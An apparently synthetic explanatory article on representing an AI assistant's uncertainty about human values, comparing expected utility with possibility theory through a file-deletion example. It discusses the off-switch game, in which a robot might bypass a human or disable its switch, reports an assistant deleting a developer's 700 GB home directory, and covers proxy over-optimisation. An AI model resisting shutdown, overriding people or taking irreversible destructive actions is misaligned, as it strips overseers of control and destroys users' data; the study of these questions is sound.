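# Alternatives to probability for representing an AI's uncertainty about human values

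## What an assistant does not know about what people want

An AI system that acts for a person usually has to act before it knows exactly what the person wants. Instructions are short, people leave out what seems obvious to them, and sometimes they have not made up their minds. AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems follow human intentions and values, usually handles this uncertainty with decision theory. A utility function gives each outcome a number according to how much the person wants it. The system assigns a probability to each utility function the person might have. It then calculates each available action's expected utility, which is the average utility weighted by these probabilities, and chooses the action for which it is highest.

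Other researchers have proposed doing without part of this approach. Some replace the probabilities with coarser grades of plausibility, some rank the outcomes without assigning them numbers, and some doubt that human values can be described by a utility function. A small decision shows where these proposals differ.

### An instruction with three readings

Suppose a person tells an assistant with access to a computer, "Clear out my old files." At least three value hypotheses, or candidate accounts of what the person wants, fit this instruction. Under θ1, the person wants disk space. Under θ2, the person wants tidy folders, without ten years of drafts to scroll past. Under θ3, the person wants the records left untouched, perhaps because the tax office may ask for them, and meant only the clutter on the desktop. The assistant can delete the files, move them to an archive, or leave them where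 they are.

| Action | θ1: wants space | θ2: wants order | θ3: wants the records untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 | 4 | −60 |
| Archive | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are invented. Leaving the files alone always counts as 0, so positive entries are improvements on doing nothing and negative entries are harms. Under θ3, archiving is a nuisance because somebody has to move the records back, and deletion is a disaster because the records can't be recovered. Losses on this scale do happen. Habbe (2026) reported in *AI-assistenten skulle städa datorn* that a developer who wanted junk cleared from a computer lost 700 gigabytes to an AI assistant. However, the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* points to a variable collision as the cause, which is a programming fault rather than a misunderstanding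 of what the developer wanted.

### Ordinal and cardinal utility

Each column of the table can be read as ordinal or cardinal utility. Read as ordinal utility, the θ1 column means only that the person prefers deleting the files to archiving them, and archiving them to leaving them. Any other numbers in the same order, such as 100, 6 and 0, would mean the same thing. Read as cardinal utility, the column also gives the sizes of the gaps. Archiving the files is worth 6 more than leaving them, and deleting them is worth 4 more than archiving them.

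Averaging utilities requires the cardinal reading. With a probability of one third on each hypothesis, deleting has an expected utility of about −15.3, archiving 4 and leaving 0, so the assistant archives. If the 10 in the top row becomes 100, the order under θ1 does not change, but the expected utility of deleting rises to about 14.7, so the assistant deletes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory* makes the same point with two pairs of prospects whose averages swap order when one number increases, even though no ranking changes.

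The standard way to determine the sizes of the gaps, due to Frank Ramsey and later to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, uses lotteries. Suppose a person for whom θ1 is true is offered a choice between archiving for certain and a gamble that ends in deletion with probability p and in no change otherwise. If the person is indifferent when p is 0.6, archiving sits six tenths of the way from "leave" to "delete", as the entries 0, 6 and 10 express. By the same reasoning, the entry of −2 under θ3 means that the person would accept a one-in-thirty chance of losing the records for good to avoid having them archived.

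The lottery method fixes a person's utilities only up to the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature scales. *Decision Theory* notes that it therefore gives no way to compare one person's units with another's. The same problem arises between two hypotheses about a single person. Multiplying the whole θ1 column by twenty leaves the preferences it describes unchanged, including those over lotteries, but with equal probabilities the averages become 48 for deleting and 42 for archiving, which flips the decision. Averaging across the columns requires assuming that a unit under θ1 is worth as much as a unit under θ3, and no question put to a person within one hypothesis can establish that.

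### The assistance game

The most common formal model of an assistant that does not know what people want is the assistance game, in which a human and an AI share one objective that only the human knows. It follows three principles from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, restated in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025): the AI's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain about what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

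Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) defined the game formally in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The game starts with a random draw of a starting state and a parameter θ, which stands for what the human wants. Both players know the distribution of possible draws, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both observe the current state and each picks an action. Both then receive the same reward, R(s, a<sup>H</sup>, a<sup>R</sup>; θ), where s is the state and a<sup>H</sup> and a<sup>R</sup> are the human's and the robot's actions. The best pair of strategies has the highest expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that at least one best pair depends only on the current state and the robot's updated probabilities for θ. In the file example, θ is one of the three hypotheses, the state is the content of the disk,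 and asking the person a question could be one of the assistant's actions.

Because both players share the same reward, the human has a reason to teach the robot. In one of their examples, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, either two of a kind or one of each, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, a human who ignores the robot makes two staples, since staples are worth slightly more. A robot that expects this behavior concludes that θ is below one half. If it started out treating all values as equally likely, its estimate is now 0.25, and it makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to the human. Fifty of each would have been worth 50. The human does better to make one paperclip and one staple, even though that pair is worth 0.02 less than two staples, provided that the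 robot takes it as a sign that θ is near one half.

Assistance games differ from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training AI assistants on people's ratings of their answers. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) observes that RLHF does not encourage a model to stay uncertain about a user's goal, and that pursuing high ratings for single answers discourages clarifying questions. An assistance game rewards such questions when the answer is useful enough to justify asking, and under certain conditions it also gives the machine a reason to let a person switch it off. Assistance games are no longer confined to toy problems. *AssistanceZero* presents one in the video game Minecraft in which the assistant helps to build a house without seeing the plan, with over 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals.

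Hadfield-Menell and colleagues include a probability distribution in the definition of the game. The basic situation, in which the players share an objective that one of them cannot see, does not require a distribution. A set of candidate objectives or a ranking of them by plausibility could be used instead, although the theorem about updated probabilities would then need a replacement.

### Three kinds of ignorance

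**Which utility function the person has.** The table depicts this kind of ignorance. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who try to infer an agent's objective from its behaviour, have long known that behaviour doesn't fully determine the objective. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) explains that several reward functions typically fit the same behaviour, because people can do the same thing from different motives. Someone who empties the downloads folder every Friday may want space or order. More evidence helps, and asking "Will you need any of these again?" is a good way to separate θ3 from the other two. Some ambiguity will probably remain after any amount of observation. It is harmless as long as the same action is best under every remaining hypothesis, but not in a new situation where the best action depends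 on which hypothesis is true.

An assistant does not know how a person's behaviour reveals what they want. To learn from that behaviour, it needs a model that connects wants to actions. The most common one is Boltzmann rationality, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes and criticises. It makes the probability of a choice proportional to exp(βU), where U is the choice's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option.

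The inference depends heavily on β. Suppose the assistant has ruled out θ3, thinks θ1 and θ2 equally likely, and sees the person archive one old folder when deleting it was just as easy. With the table's numbers and β = 1, the probability of θ2 rises from 50 to 98 per cent. With β = 0.1, it rises only to 60 per cent. With β = −1, which describes a person who systematically picks the worse option, it falls to 2 per cent. This last model is absurd, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to exclude it. Real people also depart from the model in regular ways. For instance, they weigh losses more heavily than gains, and their choices change with how the options are framed.

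An agent is misspecified when none of its hypotheses is correct or when its model of how people behave is wrong. Skalse and Abate think that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be entirely free of misspecification, so it matters how far a small error in the model distorts the conclusion about what the person wants. The list of hypotheses can also leave out the correct one. For example, the person in the example may be leaving a job and want the old files handed to a successor. None of the three columns describes that wish, but the probabilities of θ1, θ2 and θ3 must still sum to one, so evidence against two of them makes the assistant more confident of the third. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes this failure in robots that learn from human demonstrations and from pushes on the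 arm. Even a robot that keeps track of its uncertainty assumes that one of its hypotheses is correct.

**Whether there is a utility function at all.** A single utility function assumes that for every pair of outcomes, either one is better or the two are equal. Decision theorists call this assumption completeness, and it is not obvious that people satisfy it. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a traveller choosing between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings. The traveller may prefer neither. A slight further discount on Lisbon can test whether the two are exactly equal, because it would then settle the choice. If the traveller remains undecided, the options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. For the owner of the old files, keeping ten years of photographs and freeing the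 space they take up could also be incommensurable.

From the outside, this looks much like ordinary uncertainty. Wang points out that the traveller who books Lisbon may already have preferred it, may have picked arbitrarily between incommensurable options, or may have formed a preference only by thinking it over. Records of choices cannot distinguish these cases. The difference matters because more data can help an assistant learn an existing preference but cannot reveal one if there is none. Philosophers disagree about how often people lack a preference in this way, and Wang acknowledges that a minority think hard choices are hard only because people lack knowledge. Still, doubt that people always have a preference to discover has gained ground in alignment research. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard utility functions as approximations at best, and *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*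 (2026) criticises developers for using preference data as a substitute for values.

### Knightian uncertainty

Even if a utility function exists and is on the list of hypotheses, an assistant may have no good grounds for assigning each hypothesis a probability. Having no basis for assigning probabilities is now called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases where people know the distribution of outcomes in a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past statistics, as an insurer knows the frequency of fires. He used "uncertainty" for cases too unusual to belong to such a group.

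The file example falls between the two. This person has given this instruction only once, so we can't count how often θ3 was true across identical occasions. A company with records of a million similar requests could count how many users later tried to recover what the assistant had deleted, which would turn part of the uncertainty into risk. But it would first have to decide which users resemble this one, and it would have to infer their wishes from their behaviour, which is difficult.

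Knight himself thought that the distinction between risk and uncertainty makes no difference to conduct, because a person who faces a single case puts an opinion into the form of a probability anyway and feels towards it as towards any other. Spohn (2017), in *Knightian Uncertainty Meets Ranking Theory*, suspects that Knight spoke of probability here because he had no other model of uncertainty. Several have appeared since, including possibility measures, sets of probability distributions, and plausibility orderings that leave some propositions unranked. Spohn concludes that only risk has to take a probabilistic form. Defenders of subjective probability, in the tradition of the statistician Leonard Savage, can accept that the frequencies are missing and still insist that a rational agent has degrees of belief that behave like probabilities. The two sides disagree about whether an assistant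 should use exact numbers when it has no grounds for them.

### Representation and rule

An assistant's caution can come from how it represents its uncertainty or from the rule that turns that representation, together with the utilities, into a choice. People in this debate can easily confuse the two.

Suppose an assistant gives θ1, θ2 and θ3 probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Deleting then has an expected utility of 8.76 and archiving 6.10, so an assistant that maximises expected utility deletes the files. Another assistant with the same probabilities might first rule out any action with at least a one per cent chance of a result below −50, and only then compare averages. That assistant archives the files. A third assistant might use a possibility measure instead of probabilities, treat all three hypotheses as fully plausible, and judge each action by its best result under any of them.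 It deletes the files, because 10 is the highest number in the table. The choice between probability and possibility therefore does not determine how cautious the assistant is. Since an assistant can use probabilities without averaging, an argument against averaging is not by itself an argument against probability, and defending probability is not enough to justify averaging.

The usual proposal is to represent an assistant's uncertainty about what people want as a probability distribution over utility functions, and to have the assistant choose actions that maximise expected utility. There are four competing positions.

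- Advocates of possibility measures grade the hypotheses by plausibility and the outcomes by satisfaction, on ordered scales without addition or multiplication, and in the cautious version look for an action that is satisfactory under every plausible hypothesis.
- Advocates of purely ordinal rules compare two actions by asking whether the hypotheses on which one does at least as well are jointly more plausible than those on which the other does.
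- Advocates of sets of utility functions put no weights on the members and judge each action by the member under which it fares worst.
- Advocates of incomplete or layered values hold that people leave some options unranked, or put some considerations ahead of others whatever the amounts involved, so that no single numerical utility function describes what they want.

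## The case for a probability distribution over utility functions

Engineers usually give a machine its goal by writing down an objective and leaving an optimisation algorithm to find behaviour that scores well on it. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this gets more dangerous as machines improve. People trust capable systems with more consequential work, and a better optimiser is also better at exploiting any gap between the objective as written and the one the designer had in mind. Defenders of the probabilistic approach therefore want the machine to treat what people write or say as evidence about what they want. A person is more likely to say "Clear out my old files" under some of the three value hypotheses than under others, and Bayes' rule uses these differences to update the probability P(θ) of each. In symbols,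 the expected utility of an action a is:

EU(a) = Σ<sub>θ</sub> P(θ) · U<sub>θ</sub>(a)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) divides expected utility theory into a utility function, a probability function and the norm of ranking actions by their probability-weighted average utility. Anyone who rejects the theory has to reject at least one of these parts.

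### How a small probability decides

Suppose the assistant gives θ1, θ2 and θ3 probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Deleting the files scores 7 + 1 − 3 = 5.0 and archiving them scores 4.2 + 2 − 0.1 = 6.1, so the assistant archives them. If four percentage points move from θ3 to θ1, deleting scores 7.8 and archiving 6.42, so the assistant deletes them. If θ2 stays at 0.25 and θ3 has probability p, deleting scores 8.5 − 70p and archiving 6.5 − 8p, which are equal when p is about 3.2 per cent.

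To defenders, this is how caution ought to work. The threshold depends on how bad the mistake would be, and nobody has to add a separate safety margin:

| Loss from deleting under θ3 | The assistant archives if θ3 is more likely than |
|---|---|
| 6 | 25% |
| 60 | 3.2% |
| 600 | 0.33% |

Given the same threshold, critics ask where the probability is supposed to come from. One engineer could defend 1 per cent for θ3 and another 5 per cent, and no measurement would show which was right, yet the files survive under only one of these estimates. Defenders can answer that anyone using a rule without probabilities also has to decide whether a remote possibility is worth worrying about, and that a number at least lets other people see and dispute the judgement.

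### Arguments from axioms

Several arguments aim to show that a rational agent has no alternative to probabilities. Savage's 1954 argument starts with preferences among acts, where an act assigns a consequence to each possible state of the world. Savage required these preferences to be complete and transitive, and to satisfy a continuity condition that rules out infinitely valuable consequences. He also required the sure-thing principle, which says that if two acts have the same consequences outside some event, the choice between them should depend only on their consequences inside it. An agent that satisfies the full set of axioms chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, even if it never calculates an average. Its preferences determine a unique probability function, and a utility function that is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

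Someone who thinks that people face incommensurable options will deny completeness. The sure-thing principle has a well-known counterexample, due to Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 300 balls, of which 100 are red and the rest are green or blue in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on green, because they know how many balls are red. They would also rather bet on "green or blue" than on "red or blue", because they know that 200 balls are green or blue. The second pair of bets is the first pair with a prize for blue added to both sides, so by the sure-thing principle the preference should not reverse. No assignment of probabilities fits both choices, since red would have to be both more and less likely than green. A commenter on *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability* nevertheless defends the choices as reasonable.

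Savage's theorem also assumes that a consequence has the same worth in every state, which is harder to satisfy when the uncertainty is about values. Here the states are the value hypotheses, and deleted files are worth 10 under one and −60 under another. Expected utility depends only on the products of probabilities and utilities. If every entry in the θ3 column is ten times larger and the odds of θ3 are ten times smaller, the assistant makes the same choices, so nobody can tell from its choices which part is belief and which is value. A defender can describe the consequences more fully, for example as "records deleted although the person needed them", so that each has a fixed worth. But the axioms then require preferences about impossible acts, such as one that deletes needed records in the state where nobody needs them.

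The physicist Richard Cox argued for probability in 1946 by considering only beliefs, not choices. Cox assumed that the plausibility of a proposition is a real number, that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on that of B and that of A given B, that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on that of A, and that different ways of reaching the same conclusion give the same answer. Given some smoothness conditions, any such system is probability, possibly on a different scale. A critic can deny that one number is enough to represent plausibility. In possibility theory, for instance, a proposition and its opposite can both be fully plausible, so the plausibility of one doesn't determine that of the other. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern also constructed a counterexample to Cox's result with finitely many possibilities, so the result may not apply to an assistant with only three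 hypotheses.

Dutch book arguments, which go back to Ramsey, appeal to guaranteed betting losses. Suppose an assistant values a bet that pays a dollar if θ1 is true at 70 cents, the same bet on θ2 at 25 cents, and a bet on "θ1 or θ2" at only 80 cents. A bookmaker sells it the two separate bets for 95 cents and buys the combined bet from it for 80. If θ1 or θ2 is true, the assistant collects a dollar and pays out a dollar, and if θ3 is true, no bet pays. Either way, the assistant loses 15 cents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that any set of prices that violates the probability axioms can be exploited for a guaranteed loss, and John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved in 1955 that prices that obey the axioms cannot.

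The argument assumes the assistant has a single price at which it would take either side of a bet. A cautious agent might instead buy a bet on θ1 only below 60 cents and sell one only above 80. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) identifies another premise, the Package Principle, under which the price of several bets together is the sum of their separate prices. Ellsberg's urn also gives a reason to doubt this premise. Someone might pay 20 cents for a dollar bet on green and 20 cents for one on blue, but 66 cents for the pair, because the total number of green and blue balls is known.

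Defenders of a probability distribution have a good reply to the objection that an agent can refuse to bet. An assistant can't avoid choosing, because leaving the files alone is one of its three actions and has consequences like the others. Still, having to choose one of three actions is much less demanding than having to quote a price at which anyone may buy or sell. Sequences of choices pose a more serious problem for rival rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Peter Hammond's 1988 proof that agents who don't maximise expected utility either act inconsistently over time or let something other than consequences guide them. Defenders of a rival rule have to show that the proof doesn't apply to it or that the result is tolerable.

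Even if we grant every premise, these arguments show only that an assistant's beliefs and choices should be consistent with each other. Probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 satisfy all the axioms, as do 0.74, 0.25 and 0.01, so the axioms give no reason to prefer the assistant that archives the files to the one that deletes them.

### The off switch

The most influential argument for uncertainty in AI alignment is that it gives a machine a reason to let people stop it. A machine with a fixed goal normally has a reason to keep running, since it can't achieve the goal once it is switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examined how this changes when the machine's goal is to serve a human whose preferences it doesn't fully know.

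A robot is considering an action worth u to a human. The robot can act immediately, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or press the off switch. The human knows u, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. Acting immediately is worth E[u], the average of u. A rational human allows the action when u is positive and stops it when u is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(u, 0)]. Since max(u, 0) is never less than u or 0, its average is at least as large as both E[u] and 0, and the robot never does better by disabling the switch. If the robot assigns some probability to u being positive and some to u being negative, waiting is strictly better.

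If the proposed action is deletion and the probabilities are 0.74, 0.25 and 0.01, deleting outright has an expected utility of 7.8. Proposing deletion and waiting has an expected utility of 0.74 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.01 × 0 = 8.4, because under θ3 the person says no. The veto adds 0.6 by removing a 1 per cent chance of losing 60. The assistant therefore has a reason to wait even though it is 99 per cent sure that the person would be happy with deletion.

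The robot must also expect to learn something from the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent that can't learn more about its objective behaves exactly as if it had replaced all the candidate utility functions with their average. In the file example, it would act as if it were certain that deletion was worth 7.8. Similarly, if the switch goes off at random, as when lightning strikes, waiting is worth some fraction of E[u] and the robot generally has no reason to prefer it, because the incentive to wait comes from the link between the human's decision and the value of the action.

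The result supports probabilities in particular less strongly than it first seems to. If the human is rational and can veto an action without any loss of utility, waiting is at least as good as either alternative under every hypothesis. Any decision rule will therefore permit waiting if it never ranks an action below another that does no better under any hypothesis. Probabilities let the assistant calculate how much waiting is worth, which it needs to know when asking reduces utility. In the example, it should interrupt the person only if the interruption reduces utility by less than 0.6.

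### When the person makes mistakes

People sometimes press the wrong button. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) reduces the game to two probabilities, one that the human acts rationally and one that the human prefers the action. The file example can be simplified in a similar way by assuming that the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, whatever is at stake. Proposing deletion is then worth 8.4(1 − e) − 0.6e, or 8.4 − 9e. This falls below 7.8, the value of deleting without asking, once e exceeds one in fifteen. If the assistant becomes more confident and lowers the probability of θ3 to 0.001, with the difference going to θ1, the limit drops to about one error in 140 answers. If the assistant is completely certain, the limit is zero, so it will wait only for a person who never errs.

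Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool. The car's estimate of what it should do is more reliable than the toddler's, so putting an off switch within the child's reach would be irresponsible. Overriding people therefore isn't always a flaw in the model. But a machine with too much confidence in its own estimate would also override a competent adult.

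They also analysed a more realistic kind of error, in which the human is less likely to make a mistake the more is at stake. With a bell-shaped belief about u that has mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(u)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π(u) is the probability that the human allows an action worth u, and π′(u) is how steeply this probability rises with u. C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty gives the robot more reason to wait only to the extent that the human's decisions track u. The second term is the robot's expected loss if the overruling were random. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when the human is imperfectly rational, a robot keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty is not enough to guarantee this.

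A machine can be too uncertain about what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that serves many customers and receives a noisy signal of what each one wants. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. More uncertainty than that made it defer more readily but serve its customers less well, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes how a robot that is too uncertain keeps handing decisions back and becomes too inefficient to be useful.

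A perfectly rational human can also lack relevant information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a person's computer is equally likely to run an old or a new operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant writes code that is equally likely to suit the old system or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. Code that matches the system is worth 3 on the old one and 5 on the new one. New code crashes the old system, which is worth −5, while old code fails harmlessly on the new system, which is worth −1. If the assistant always asks before running code, the person's best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The paper also shows that giving the person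 more information can make the assistant ask less often. The original theorem assumes that the human knows everything relevant, which is a strong assumption when the assistant has read thousands of files its user has forgotten.

### Armstrong and Demski on mixtures

The off-switch argument works while the machine can still learn from people. Stuart Armstrong and Abram Demski, two alignment researchers, disagreed about what happens when the machine has learned what it can and several hypotheses remain. They were worried about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once people or machines start optimising for it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the effect in language models by using a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges and training a second model to imitate its ratings. They describe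 how optimising too hard against the second model can lower the gold-standard score it was trained to predict.

Armstrong thought that a machine could avoid this and still maximise expected utility if its designers told it what they knew about their own ignorance. In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, from 2018, an agent has 1,000 units of effort to spend on 1,005 variables, with diminishing returns for each. It knows that people care about 105 of them, but it can identify only five. If its utility function contains only those five, it puts 200 units into each and ignores the rest. If the function is the average of the 105 variables that matter, the agent spreads its effort more widely but still neglects "stiff" variables, which take 40 times as much effort to improve. Armstrong then made the utility function the lowest value among the 105, to express the idea that losing any one important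 thing can ruin the whole. With 40 stiff variables, the chance that people care about at least one is close to 99 per cent, and the agent puts effort into all 1,005 variables.

This agent always maximises expected utility, but most of its caution comes from the shape of the utility function Armstrong gave it. When only a few variables are stiff, it gambles that nobody cares about them.

Armstrong (2019), *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, extended the idea to cases where people misjudge how much they don't know. In its example, a robot crossing a grid is penalised for running over a baby, so it avoids the baby and smashes vases instead. If the robot is told that about one object in six matters, at a tenth of the baby's value, it chooses a more careful route. If people keep raising their estimate after each accident, from one in twelve to one in nine to one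 in six, the robot can notice the trend and assume one in three before they do. The researcher Wei Dai asked in the comments how a machine would discover a mistake to which its model gave no probability. Armstrong replied that this part of the proposal was "more aspirational" and underdeveloped.

Demski argued in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that if each candidate utility function is a flawed proxy, their weighted average is a flawed proxy too. The average may be a better proxy that withstands more optimisation, but Demski saw no reason why it wouldn't eventually fail. Averaging encourages some hedging, but it also rewards actions that are terrible under one hypothesis if they bring moderate gains under many others.

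In Demski's argument about weights, every utility function is on a scale from 0 to 1 and the true one has a weight of w. An option that is perfect for the true function and worthless for all the others scores w. An option that is worthless for the true function and perfect for all the others scores 1 − w, which is higher whenever w is below one half. If w is above one half and some option fully satisfies the true function, the chosen option cannot be worthless for it. At w = 0.6, for example, the chosen option must give the true function at least a third of its maximum. Below one half there is no such guarantee, so a function with a weight of 40 per cent will not necessarily get 40 per cent of the resources.

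Armstrong replied that this holds only if the true utility function is roughly linear in resources. Suppose a machine has 100 units of metal and assigns probability 0.6 to people wanting paperclips and 0.4 to their wanting staples. If every item is worth the same, it makes 100 paperclips. If the value of each product grows with the square root of its quantity, it makes about 69 paperclips and 31 staples. Large losses give unlikely hypotheses even more influence on the choice. In the file example, if θ3 has a probability of 1 per cent, the assistant deletes the records when their loss counts as 60. When the loss counts as 600, deletion scores only 2.4 and the assistant archives them.

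Both arguments are sound, but they rest on different assumptions. Demski's bound describes the worst case when all hypotheses share a scale from 0 to 1, so the losses under one hypothesis can't be treated as ten times as serious as those under another. Armstrong's reply drops that restriction, so it depends on somebody knowing how steep the losses are and how to compare them across hypotheses. Demski conceded that more assumptions could help. He suggested that hypotheses that fit the same evidence about people will tend to agree, which makes it harder for a plan to do well under most of them and very badly under one. He doubted that this was enough, because a powerful optimiser looks for unusual plans and the hypotheses agree least about those.

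A commenter objected that an uncertain machine would ask before carrying out such a plan. Demski agreed for moderately capable systems, but noted that there is a limit to what any machine should give up for information, and that some hypotheses may remain indistinguishable after every question worth asking. He mentioned that multiplying the utilities, with the weights as exponents, instead of adding them would never sacrifice a hypothesis completely, because a zero under any hypothesis makes the product zero. In the metal example, this gives 60 paperclips and 40 staples. But maximising this product is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of utility, so a Bayesian can adopt it by building in stronger diminishing returns.

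Armstrong turned this kind of absorption into a general argument in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021). Anyone who prefers to judge actions by the worst utility function must have a reason to expect better results, and a designer who knows that reason can write it into the utilities and weigh it against other gains. A pure worst-case rule can't make such trade-offs. If one important variable is already in a terrible state, an AI following the rule will sacrifice any amount of everything else for a tiny chance of improving it. Armstrong allowed that people may be so bad at writing down their trade-offs that the worst-case rule is safer in practice, though he thought the Bayesian mixture would probably do better. He also conceded that no mixture helps if all the candidate utility functions omit a variable people care about. For example, if they include only economic output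 and human survival, the AI will not protect happiness, whatever probabilities its designers assign.

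## The case for possibility measures and qualitative utilities

An engineer who can't tell whether θ3 has a probability of 1 per cent or 5 per cent could probably say that θ1 is the natural reading of "Clear out my old files", that θ2 would not be very surprising, and that θ3 would be surprising but not absurd. Possibility theory provides a way to make decisions from such judgements. It keeps the list of value hypotheses but replaces probabilities with grades of plausibility and numerical utilities with grades of satisfaction.

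### Possibility and necessity

A possibility distribution gives each hypothesis θ a grade π(θ) on an ordered scale. On a scale from 0 to 4, a grade of 0 means the hypothesis is ruled out, and a grade of 4 means that nothing the assistant knows counts against it. At least one hypothesis must have the top grade. The engineer might give θ1, θ2 and θ3 the grades 4, 3 and 2. Only the order of these numbers matters, and they don't have to add up to a fixed total.

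The possibility of an event A, which here means a set of hypotheses, is the grade of its most plausible member:

Π(A) = max<sub>θ in A</sub> π(θ)

The necessity of A expresses how certain the assistant is that A is true. It is the reversed possibility of the complement of A, which contains all the other hypotheses:

N(A) = n(Π(not A))

The function n reverses the scale, so 4 becomes 0, 3 becomes 1 and 2 stays at 2. For example, the person can do without the records under θ1 and θ2 but not under θ3. Since θ3 has a possibility of 2, the assistant is certain to degree 2 that the person can do without them.

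| Event | Possibility | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| θ1 | 4 | 1 |
| θ2 | 3 | 0 |
| θ3 | 2 | 0 |
| θ1 or θ2 | 4 | 2 |
| θ2 or θ3 | 3 | 0 |

In the 1950s the economist G. L. S. Shackle similarly described uncertainty by how surprised a person would be to see an event happen. Lotfi Zadeh, the computer scientist who invented fuzzy sets, introduced possibility theory in 1978, and Didier Dubois and Henri Prade developed it further. A grade of possibility expresses uncertainty, but the theory's origin in fuzzy sets makes it easy to mistake for a degree of truth. In the example, the person either wants the records untouched or doesn't, and the assistant doesn't know which. The grade of 2 for θ3 reflects that uncertainty and doesn't mean that the person half wants to keep the records.

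### Ignorance and the uniform prior

An assistant that knows nothing about which hypothesis is true can give all three the grade 4. Every event that leaves out at least one hypothesis then has a necessity of 0, so the assistant isn't at all certain of it. An assistant that uses probabilities usually represents the same state with a uniform prior, which gives each hypothesis one third. The assistant then treats the person as twice as likely to be able to do without the records as to need them, although it has no evidence either way.

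Suppose a designer now splits θ1 in two, because the person might want space on the laptop or in a cloud account. With a uniform prior over the four hypotheses, the ratio rises from 2:1 to 3:1, although nobody has learned anything about the person. With possibility grades, the split changes nothing, because "needs the records" and "can do without them" both keep a possibility of 4. Destercke (2026), in *Uncertainty in preference modelling*, calls this effect of the uniform prior "spontaneous generation of knowledge". Destercke's example is a traveller who weighs two criteria, such as cost and comfort. Of six candidate values for the weight of the first criterion, three lie above 0.55. Adding a seventh candidate at 0.5 lowers the probability of a weight above 0.55 from three in six to three in seven.

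The economists Leonid Hurwicz and Kenneth Arrow turned this complaint into axioms for decisions under complete ignorance. Renaming the possible states of the world should not affect a choice, nor should deleting a state that has the same results as another. Giang (2016), in *Subjective foundation of possibility theory*, points out that no probability distribution satisfies both conditions.

A Bayesian can reply that they don't have to spread probability evenly over an arbitrary list. A designer who splits θ1 should divide its probability among the variants, and a second layer of probabilities can express doubt about the first. Destercke accepts these repairs as one reasonable option. They require the designer to know which hypotheses are variants of each other, which is harder when a machine generates the list.

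### Possibility as an upper bound on probability

If the grades are numbers from 0 to 1, we can also read them as limits on probabilities. Suppose θ1, θ2 and θ3 have the grades 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and an event's probability can't exceed its possibility. Then the probability of θ3 is at most 10 per cent, and that of "θ2 or θ3" is at most 50 per cent. The probability of θ1 is therefore at least 50 per cent, which is its necessity. All the probability distributions within these limits form a credal set, which represents a belief without assigning weights to the distributions in it.

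The probability distributions (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) and (0.74, 0.25, 0.01) both lie within these limits, but an expected utility maximiser would archive the files under the first and delete them under the second. Two engineers who disagree about these numbers could still agree on the possibility distribution.

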